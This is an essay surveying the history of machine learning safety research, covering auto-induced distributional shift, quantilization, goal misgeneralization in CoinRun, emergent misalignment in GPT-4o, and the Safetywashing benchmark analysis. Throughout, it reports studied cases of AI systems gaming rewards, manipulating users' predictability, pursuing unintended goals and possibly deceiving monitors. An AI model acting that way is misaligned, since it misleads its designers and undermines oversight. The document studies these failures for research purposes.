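*Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, studied distributional shifts that a learning system causes itself. A self-driving car trained in California also faces a shift when it meets snow, but it did not cause that shift. Krakovna gives the example of a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. Waking the owner very early makes the answer easier to predict, so the robot scores better without becoming better at predicting.

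An incentive like this can exist without affecting what a system learns. Many learning algorithms consider only the present prediction, so they don't reward making later ones easier. Krueger and colleagues called the incentive "hidden" in such cases and asked whether changing the training method could reveal it.

In a longer version of the work, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had an agent play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It received these rewards:

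| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds half a point to the current round's reward and subtracts a whole point from the next round's. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agents only on the current round's reward, intending them to defect. Cooperation was the unwanted behaviour because it meant giving up reward now to get more in the next round.

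With ordinary training, the agents almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Agents that happen to cooperate reach better situations, so they score higher and get copied. In large populations, cooperation often became common, although the rewards were the same and no agent had learned to plan ahead.

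Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the average reward of each action, sometimes failed without any population. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly received −0.5 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating, which could make cooperation look about as good as defection.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the agents through copies of the environment so that each investment benefits a different agent from the one that made it. In most tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, but cooperation could still reach 20% with ten agents and selection after every step.

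Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing an article increased users' interest in similar ones, and users came back less often if the top article did not interest them. Population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Context swapping did not work well here. Because they built the simulation so that recommendations changed users, the result is evidence about training methods, not about how much real news feeds change people.

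### Imitating the better demonstrations

An agent that maximises a faulty reward tends to find the cases where the reward is most wrong. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested a way to limit this that Jessica Taylor, an organiser of the 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, had proposed. A quantilizer works in three steps:

1. Collect demonstrations of people doing the task.
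2. Rank them by the reward the designer wrote down.
3. Choose at random among the top fraction q and imitate the choice.

When q is 1, this is plain imitation. As q approaches zero, the agent picks whichever demonstrated behaviour has the highest written reward. In between, there is a limit on how often it can do anything unusual. If people take action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability

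Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Suppose one demonstration in 1,000 contains a disastrous trick that scores well. With q = 0.1, the agent uses the trick at most one time in 100, whereas an ordinary RL agent might use it every time.

If the written reward never underestimates how well the agent is doing, and overestimates the demonstrations by k points on average, it overestimates the quantilizer's performance by at most k/q points on average. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the limit is ten points. A smaller q gives a higher written reward but allows a larger hidden loss. If the written reward can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation comes with a guarantee.

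Carey tried this in three simulated tasks, comparing quantilizers with imitation and with RL agents that maximised the written reward. In Mountain Car, which rewarded being far to the right, the RL agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. In pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely.

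Quantilizers earned more true reward than the RL agents in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping robot task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Krakovna's summary that quantilization beat both alternatives in every task is therefore too favourable. The experiments also give the theory little support, because its guarantee applied only in pinball and the quantilizers did best with the robot.

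*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses several ways to limit how strongly a system optimises. It rejects one conservative kind because restricting all of an agent's planning would reduce performance too much. It is more positive about training that looks only a short way ahead, which Krueger and colleagues had found hard to guarantee. For agents that write software, it describes a proposal to keep writing tests and writing code out of the same training horizon, because an agent could otherwise earn reward by writing tests that its own code would easily pass.

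### Traps and advisers

The cost limits in Safety Gym allow a robot some accidents while it learns. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) deals with mistakes that an agent can make only once. Suppose action a earns one point every time, while action b leads to a state where the agent earns nothing forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, no algorithm can guarantee avoiding the trap. Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent starts again after each attempt. Neither assumption is realistic for an agent that controls a spaceship or operates on a patient.

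Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. It keeps a list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a hypothesis at random, giving likelier ones a higher chance, and follow its best policy for a while.
2. Before each action, check whether the adviser might take that action according to every hypothesis still on the list.
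3. If so, take the action. If not, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities, and drop any hypothesis that has become very unlikely.

The check works because Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap, so any action the adviser might take is safe. In the two-action example, one delegation is enough, because once the adviser has chosen action a, the agent can rule out the hypothesis that it leads to the trap.

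Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. With a discount factor γ, the agent plans over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proved that the average regret per step is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows roughly in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the upper bound on its average regret falls to a tenth, and the number of delegations rises only about tenfold.

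The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least some minimum chance of choosing the best action in every state. The proof also requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the correct one, and a reward function that the agent already knows. The result therefore concerns safe exploration more than wrong objectives, although it was filed under long-term safety.

### Lava after a few training levels

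Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) let their agents make fatal mistakes in simulation, then tested whether they would avoid the same dangers in new environments. Each environment was a five-by-five grid with one goal and one square of lava. A standard agent trained on 1,000 grids did nearly perfectly on them but still sometimes walked into lava on a new one.

Two changes helped: an ensemble of nine networks that averaged their estimates of how good each action was, and a classifier that blocked actions it predicted would be catastrophic. The classifier reduced deaths, but with more than 100 training grids it also made the agent reach the goal less often than the standard agent, possibly because it blocked too many harmless actions. Fewer deaths would usually be worth that loss for a robot near a real hazard.

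A longer version of the paper, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, added a simplified form of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps from the left side of a level to a coin on the right. Ensembles of five agents fell into lava about as often as single agents did. OATML (2019), the Oxford group behind the work, suspected that averaging made the agents' movements less coherent from one step to the next. This matters in CoinRun because a jump can take about five steps to land, and the agent cannot change course in mid-air.

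Disagreement within the ensemble helped predict a catastrophe, so the agent could ask a person to intervene. It helped most when the agents had trained on only ten levels and the catastrophe was one step away. But by then an agent on its way into the lava would already be in the air, and taking over the controls would not save it. The disagreement helped less with earlier warnings, which would be more useful.

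### Objective robustness

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), presented at UDL, used CoinRun to demonstrate a failure in which the agent plays well but goes to the wrong place. This differs from the failure of an agent that jumps into lava it was trying to avoid.

They distinguished two ways an agent can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In a failure of capability, it no longer does anything useful. In a failure of objective robustness, it stays competent but acts as if it were maximising a different reward R′ from the reward R it was trained on. This differs from reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score from a badly chosen reward, as the boat does when it collects points without finishing the race. An agent with the wrong objective gets a low score even if the designer chose the reward perfectly.

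Koch and colleagues argued that the second failure could be more dangerous because a more capable agent can do more damage pursuing the wrong objective. They described the harm from incompetence as limited to accidents, which is true of a video game, but an incompetent agent running a power station could also cause a disaster. Their stronger point is that greater ability usually prevents accidents but makes an agent with the wrong objective more dangerous.

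### The coin at the end of the level

In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same reward. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then placed the coin at random. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran to the end and collected the coin only when it was in the way.

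They also trained agents with the coin placed at random 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The agents skipped the coin less often as the percentage rose, and 2% was enough to cut skipping to about a third. But they also died or got stuck more often, so part of the improvement may have come with a loss of ability.

The result has held up in later work. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that an agent trained in the usual way typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. An agent trained with coins spread over just the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. The team included Krakovna and Uesato, who had organised the 2019 ICLR workshop, and Kenton, who had presented there.

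*CoinRun* (2023) reports that in another replication, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. A coin often lies on the way to the end of a level, so the percentage of coins collected is weak evidence of whether an agent was heading for them.

Koch and colleagues ran three more experiments in mazes:

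| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| A yellow gem, placed at random | A yellow star and a red gem | Nearly always went to the yellow star |
| Twice as many chests as keys, with reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest |

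In CoinRun and the first maze, the agent could rely on position alone, which may have been easier to learn than the object's appearance. The gem experiment removed that shortcut, and the agent followed colour instead of shape. This isn't clearly a mistake, because nothing in training indicated whether the reward was for yellow things or for gems. Keys earned no reward themselves, but when they were scarce, collecting as many as possible was a good way to open chests.

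According to Koch and colleagues, such failures require three conditions. The training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work in a new environment. A simpler or more easily noticed objective must earn nearly the same reward in training as the intended one. The two objectives must later require different behavior. The researchers thought the first two conditions would hold in almost any realistic task, but acknowledged that small games could not prove that the failure would occur in the systems people were worried about.

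### How the paper reached UDL

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) was the main inspiration for the paper. It analysed "mesa-optimization", in which a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, possibly one its designers did not intend. Koch and colleagues left out most of this analysis and did not claim that their agents searched for anything or contained an explicit objective. They presented the problem as a neglected kind of out-of-distribution failure, alongside examples such as a classifier that recognises cows in Alpine pastures but not on a beach.

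This description was accurate and suited UDL. The team had met through the AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together to work on safety research, and the camp and Open Philanthropy funded them. Their paper is listed between two papers on epistemic uncertainty in UDL's *Accepted Papers*.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the paper with Krueger as an additional author, then appeared as a poster at ICML's main conference. Workshops were meant to provide this route. The new title replaced "objective robustness" with "goal misgeneralization", a term that alignment researchers still use. The conference keywords included robustness in deep learning as well as fairness, equity, justice and safety.

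### Does the agent have a goal?

Koch and colleagues used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does. On this definition, the agent's goal can be to reach the end of the level even if its network doesn't represent the end of the level anywhere. Similarly, a chess program can be said to want to protect its queen if that helps to predict its moves.

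An agent's behaviour may be consistent with several goals. Koch and colleagues described the agent in the key maze as trying to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. It might equally have learned to collect all the keys first and then open the chests, which would still open every chest and only waste time. The two descriptions imply different dangers, and watching the agent in one kind of maze may not be enough to tell which is correct.

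The longer version tried to make the definition more precise by adapting a test from Laurent Orseau and colleagues. For a path τ across a grid of 20 by 20 squares, it compares two explanations. One is an agent that heads for some square but makes a random move with probability ε. Since nobody knows ε, the test averages over all its possible values:

p(τ | goal) = ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | goal) dε

The other explanation is that the path came from a "device" that chooses each move by a fixed rule, based on what is directly in front of it. If the first explanation makes the path more probable, it makes sense to speak of a goal. The researchers used artificial paths that imitated the two kinds of failure, such as one that goes efficiently to the wrong square and one that wanders at random. These tests show how to measure the distinction in a simple case, but they do not settle what the CoinRun agent had learned.

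They also examined the part of the CoinRun agent's network that estimates future reward. Its estimate depended strongly on the wall at the end of the level and only occasionally on the coin. The researchers concluded that the wall seemed more important, but they did not conclude that the coin was irrelevant.

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, welcomed the CoinRun result in the *Alignment Newsletter* in June 2021 as a particularly clear example. The same issue described two ways to think about the problem. The first is to look for an objective inside the model and check whether it matches the training objective. The second is to consider only how the model behaves in new conditions, and whether it might do something competent and catastrophic. Shah strongly preferred the second, but noted that its description came partly from his own talks and comments. The second approach avoids the argument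 about goals, but a developer still has to predict which new conditions will matter.

Work on language models has since raised similar questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure, so the model had apparently learned something broader than how to write it. The parallel with CoinRun is partial, because the insecure-code examples showed bad behaviour from the start, whereas collecting the coin was what the designers wanted.

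### Shah and Hadfield-Menell at the control workshop

That December, Shah (2021) gave a half-hour invited talk at the NeurIPS workshop on safe and robust control. The conference's page for the talk has no title or abstract, so what he said is uncertain. Control researchers would have found his preferred description of alignment fairly easy to follow, since it requires good behaviour in training and no catastrophe on any input. They would recognise the second requirement as similar to requiring that a system never enter a forbidden state, although in Shah's version nobody has listed the forbidden states.

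Dylan Hadfield-Menell had more time in front of the audience than any invited speaker. According to the NeurIPS programme, he spent an hour on the panel and another in the debate. The accepted papers included one by Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues on avoiding side effects by considering others.

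## Did the framing narrow what counted as safety?

In 2019, a researcher studying adversarial robustness could download CIFAR-10, run a published attack on a network and have a score within a day. Calibration was about as easy to measure, since the expected calibration error needs only a network's predictions and the right answers. Nobody had a comparable dataset or score for whether people could supervise a system whose work they couldn't check, whether a system would deceive them, or how much it would help somebody do harm. Critics of treating safety as reliability complain that it drew people towards problems that were already easy to measure, until the others hardly looked like safety research.

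The calls for papers give some support to the view that the framing narrowed what counted as safety. UDL's organisers never asked for work on choosing the right objective, and the 2019 call for Safe Machine Learning did not list scalable oversight, deception or misuse as topics.

But ICLR's call did invite papers on reward hacking, side effects and interruptibility, and by Krakovna's count most submissions were on other topics. If a narrow description of safety had been the main obstacle, this broad call should have drawn more alignment papers. Perhaps few people had any to send. A call goes out a few months before a workshop, which is enough time to finish an existing project but not to develop a new field.

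Surveys also suggest that more people approved of safety research than did it. In a 2016 survey, 47% of machine learning researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a later survey, found that support had grown significantly, though the two surveys may have defined safety differently. Only 15% of the later respondents called themselves "very familiar" with AI safety, which the questionnaire explained as having worked on it. Some of them probably worked on robustness, so the share working on alignment would have been smaller.

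Researchers also had little to experiment on for some of the missing topics. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) warned that advanced systems might learn to deceive the people monitoring them. Its examples were simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" under observation and Volkswagen cars that cheated emissions tests, but neither was a machine learning model that a doctoral student could have studied.

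The supply of authors depends partly on the framing, though. Toner and Acharya's figures suggest that plenty of people in robotics had relevant skills but little reason to think of their work as safety research. Students also choose topics partly based on what earlier students published. If the prestige of adversarial examples drew people away from other problems, it did so over several years, so the response to a single call for papers can't show whether that happened.

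### Critch's ratings

In 2020, two participants in the earlier workshops questioned how much such work would help with the largest risks. Andrew Critch had helped organise the 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, and David Krueger had presented at Safe Machine Learning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examined 29 research directions that might help prevent AI from causing human extinction. Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed this risk explicitly and at length.

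Critch and Krueger suggested that this was partly because most relevant work also applied to smaller problems, and researchers described it in those terms to keep it concrete. They thought this was good because it let people worried about extinction collaborate with people working on current systems. One of their 29 directions, "calibrated confidence reports", would have been familiar to researchers publishing at UDL. But they warned that a method that worked on current systems and failed on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

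ARCHES did not rank its directions. Five months later, Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave ten existing areas scores out of ten, which Critch called entirely subjective:

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
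| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent RL | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

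Computational social choice studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they decide.

Critch gave out-of-distribution robustness a low score for two reasons. Companies would mostly use progress on it to release more AI products sooner, and the researchers involved rarely thought deeply about society, which left the field "collectively blind" to the consequences of its work. Critch expected robustness to get plenty of attention anyway, because technology companies cannot sell products that break when conditions change.

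Paul Christiano disputed the first reason in a comment. That reason holds only if companies release a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so that better research changes only the release date. Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh several qualities together.

Suppose a delivery robot's reliability and speed both start at zero and rise by one point a year, and robustness research adds two points to its reliability. If the company waits for a reliability of five, the research lets it release the robot after three years instead of five, but the released robot is no more reliable than it would have been without the research. If the company waits until reliability and speed add up to ten, the research lets it release the robot after four years instead of five, with a reliability of six instead of five.

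Critch replied that reliability matters so much to these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered data on how companies decide. Critch's assumption probably fits products like aircraft better than it fits chatbots, which companies have released even when the chatbots still made frequent mistakes.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how hard the problem is. Critch calculated that if people run an AI operation a million times, they need to be 99.99994% sure that each run is safe to be even 55% sure that all of them are. An operation might be safe in its first thousand runs, under controlled conditions, and then become dangerous as the world changes. Christiano pointed out that testing whether a property will keep holding in new conditions is basically the goal of robustness research, and asked why Critch rated work on it so low.

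Critch gave preference learning, which teaches a system what a person wants, the same score as robustness, and rated the near-term topics of interpretability and fairness much higher. These ratings don't support a simple complaint that reliability crowded out alignment. Critch thought that making each system serve its own user would not be enough, because many such systems could still harm society together. In Critch's view, computer scientists could help most by showing in advance that something the public might later demand, such as fair or accountable AI, was technically possible. Companies would then find it harder to say that nobody knew how to do it.

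Others who worried about extinction disagreed with this too. Christiano replied that systems are less likely to do things nobody wants if developers can control what those systems are trying to do. Daniel Filan objected that public demands for accountability can be unjust or ineffective, for instance when an industry captures its regulator.

Critch's post uses "AI safety" to mean getting systems to avoid risks of any size, from car accidents upwards, with preventing extinction as one extreme case. Critch did not want to stop the people at UDL from using the term, but worried about the assumption that progress on the general problem would also solve the extreme one. Critch also praised Thomas Dietterich, one of UDL's organisers, for trying, in a paper with eight citations, to connect robustness with how human institutions avoid disasters.

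### Four kinds of safety problem

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* shows how four researchers, three of whom had organised workshops between 2018 and 2021, thought the subject should be divided by the end of that period. They were Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman of OpenAI. They kept robustness and added three other areas:

| Area | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
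| Robustness | Withstand attackers and unusual events | A stop sign printed on a shirt; malware that evades a detector |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse and unexpected behaviour | Anomaly detection, calibration, hidden triggers, deception |
| Alignment | Build systems that represent and safely pursue human values | Learning what people value; preventing systems from gaming a measure |
| Systemic safety | Reduce hazards in a system's surroundings | Using machine learning to repair insecure code or to inform decisions |

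Hendrycks and colleagues put UDL's two main subjects in different areas, keeping distribution shift under robustness and placing calibration under monitoring. They classed calibration as monitoring because a person overseeing a system needs to know when to trust it and when to override it. They also put anomaly detection, which includes out-of-distribution detection, under monitoring, and gave it the second purpose of detecting misuse. People who misuse a system have a reason to try new methods, since operators can spot familiar ones more easily. A detector of unusual inputs might therefore catch both a photograph that a classifier can't handle and a person using a model to plan a cyberattack.

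The same method could therefore serve a purpose that UDL's calls had not mentioned. This suggests that the reliability framing may have obscured some uses of existing work as well as discouraging other work. But an attacker may use AI to make an unusual request look ordinary, so a detector that works on photographs might still miss it.

They also asked for broader research on robustness, and advised people who studied adversarial examples not to focus too much on the norm ball or any other single simplification. Beyond classification, they wanted work on agents that act competently but do the wrong thing, such as a digital assistant that can pay for a flight but books the wrong destination. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin had failed in a similar way.

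Their definition of the field was more selective than these examples suggest. They concentrated on problems that were likely to get worse as systems became more capable, or to become harder during the decade for some other reason. A weakness that would disappear as networks became more accurate was therefore a poor candidate, however much harm it did at the time.

The intended audience still affected how they wrote. In a later series of posts, Pragmatic AI Safety, Hendrycks explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. This is the most direct evidence that researchers adapted their descriptions of safety to suit the wider field. But the paper included deception, weapons research and systems that seek power, so in this case the audience seems to have affected the reasons they gave more than the topics they chose.

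The organisers of a 2022 NeurIPS workshop adopted the same four areas but were more open about existential risks. Their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, called it the first workshop at a top machine learning conference, as far as they knew, to emphasise and explicitly discuss such risks. They offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for authors who explained how their work related to existential risks. The total was nearly 30 times what Open Philanthropy had given for prizes at ICLR's 2020 security workshop.

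Authors had to engage with existing arguments about existential risk, or with strategies for reducing it, to win one of the second set of prizes, but they did not have to change their research. A paper on anomaly detection that suited UDL in 2021 could fit this workshop with a few extra paragraphs. The prizes may have led some authors to think harder about why their work mattered, and others to learn which arguments the judges liked.

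### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

The original complaint assumes that reliability had good measures and other safety problems did not. By 2024, researchers had built datasets for many of those other problems, so it was possible to check this assumption. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores on safety benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper, which appeared in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings.

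Their method for language models had three steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on a range of ordinary tests, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
2. Combine them into one capability score, giving more weight to the tests that best separate strong models from weak ones.
3. Rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and measure how closely the two rankings agree.

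A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the ordinary tests among the 26 chatbots and other instruction-trained models they used. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet instead. They scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model.

| Subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
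|---|---|---|
| Calibration, language models | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Calibration, language models | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration, image classifiers | Root-mean-square calibration error | 15.2% |
| Calibration, image classifiers | Brier score | 98.5% |
| Robustness, images | PGD attack on ImageNet pictures | −41.8% |
| Robustness, images | ImageNet-A, unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
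| Robustness, text | ANLI, sentences written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Resisting requests for harmful content | GCG, an automated attack | −28.4% |
| Alignment with preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Oversight | GPQA, difficult science questions | 77.7% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
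| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

More accurate models were only slightly more likely to do well on calibration, UDL's most characteristic subject. This was measured by root-mean-square calibration error, which is similar to the expected calibration error used in UDL papers. Chat training, which teaches a model to give answers people like, made calibration worse, with an error 11.5% higher on average than in the base models.

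The Brier score behaves differently because it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. If a(c) is the share of answers that are right among those given with confidence c, the squared error of the confidence can be split into two parts:

average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c)(1 − a(c))

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration, and the second part shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, where lower is better. A model that is always 99% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident but scores about 0.10. Someone comparing their Brier scores would wrongly conclude that the second model was better calibrated. The score is still useful for comparing methods on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes.

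The results for robustness were split. The PGD attack measured a kind of robustness that general accuracy did not provide, though critics complained that its norm ball was unrealistic. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs, almost exactly followed ordinary accuracy, which fits the trend in "Accuracy on the Line". Some of the reliability work at these workshops would therefore probably have happened anyway as networks improved, and some would not.

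Topics closer to alignment had no general advantage. MT-Bench measures whether a model gives the kind of answers people prefer, which more capable models tend to do. But more capable models were also more prone to flattery and had more dangerous knowledge, and workshops on reliability had not asked for work on either problem.

Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A test that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. Calibration may be distinct from capability and still matter less to safety than deception does.

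The result for oversight is weaker than it looks. GPQA was designed to supply questions for experiments in which people try to get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do, but the 77.7% correlation is for how well models answer those questions themselves. Better models unsurprisingly know more science, and this doesn't show whether a method of supervising them works. It does show that a dataset made for oversight research can produce a score that doesn't measure oversight.

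Ren and colleagues also thought that good intentions were not enough to ensure that a benchmark measured safety separately from general ability. Early researchers on corrupted images had proposed measures that controlled for a network's general ability, but later ones returned to measures that did not. Ren and colleagues were probably referring to early measures like the relative corruption error that came with ImageNet-C. If a safety score becomes popular and rises with capability, developers can improve it just by training a larger model.

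*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the work on the forum LessWrong, where two readers questioned the method. One of them, nostalgebraist, pointed out that the size of the improvement matters as well as the correlation. Because the method compares rankings, the correlation would be 100% if each of 26 models scored a tenth of a point more than the next weakest one. The best and worst models would then be only 2.5 points apart, too little to present as a great advance in safety. The author adamk largely agreed.

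The other reader, shash42, argued that the correlations might reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable, but their developers have also had more time to apply safety research, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. If developers began removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP would turn positive even though the questions hadn't changed. adamk agreed that the correlations don't show cause and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a starting point for judging which problems will remain as models improve.

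This objection weakens any forecast based on the figures, but it matters less for whether reliability research was only capability research under another name. For calibration error and PGD, the correlations among existing models are enough to show that a developer could not simply rely on greater accuracy.

### The opposite complaint

By 2025, some researchers worried about narrowing in the other direction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argued that people increasingly equated AI safety with preventing human extinction. They thought this could put off researchers who had other reasons for caring about safety, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubted that AI could cause extinction to resist safety measures.

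To show how much else there was, they reviewed research available by 1 November 2023. They searched two databases for work on AI or machine learning containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed citations from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 papers and kept 383 after removing those that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

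They sorted these into eight kinds of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, followed by lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, changing conditions and "undesirable behaviour". The last group was the smallest, and included papers on agents that resist correction or rewrite their own code, as well as the few papers that directly discussed extinction. They noticed that earlier reinforcement learning work was mainly about technical difficulties, while more recent authors explicitly mentioned aligning rewards with human goals.

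Much of the work from the period's workshops would count as safety on this view. The review's most-cited examples include Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the ImageNet-C benchmark and the safe exploration research behind Safety Gym. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see such work as continuing safety engineering in aviation and other industries, where reliability has always been a central concern.

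The search terms affected the result, however, because a search for "robust" will find many papers on robustness. The requirement that a paper give a safety motive reduces this problem, and the review is reasonable evidence that many authors used the word "safety" broadly. It can't show that they were working on the most important risks. The review also relied mainly on peer-reviewed research, while much alignment research appeared in preprints and on online forums, a gap Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged.

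In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh wrote that a credible safety agenda should still consider unlikely catastrophes while giving prominence to risks that people can "already measure and reduce". This rule is sensible for a regulator who has to act now, but for a research field it has the same drawback that critics saw in the reliability framing, because nobody can measure a new problem until somebody has worked on it.

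In a later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics, all retrieved by July 2025. The safety set combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 from 35 laboratories and other groups, individual researchers, and the NeurIPS safety workshops of 2022 to 2024. In this larger collection, misspecification was the most common kind of risk, ahead of noise and outliers.

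The label "misspecification" is misleading here because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used it mostly for poor modelling choices, overfitting and unsuitable benchmarks, and put reward hacking under lack of control. The change is therefore not clear evidence of a move from reliability towards alignment. The new sources could also explain much of the change, since many of the added papers came from organisations that work on alignment. One of the two authors sorted all the papers, using only titles and abstracts.

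Safety and ethics research also differed in where it was published. Papers on unfair decisions, and on people's inability to challenge them, came mostly from two conferences that began in 2018, one on AI, ethics and society and the other on fairness, accountability and transparency. Fairness researchers therefore already had somewhere to publish formally when ICLR's organisers invited them to the Safe Machine Learning workshop in 2019, which may help explain why it accepted only two papers on fairness. AI safety still had no peer-reviewed conference of its own when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected their papers.

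They warned that groups sharing a venue may simply divide up the work, with one side handling fairness and the other alignment, and never discuss how the problems interact. This only partly describes Safe Machine Learning, which gave each part of safety its own talks but also held a panel on what the areas had in common. Safety and ethics abstracts have since become more alike, mainly because safety abstracts have moved closer to ethics abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh thought the two fields might be converging, though some of the recent similarity could come from researchers using the same AI tools to write.
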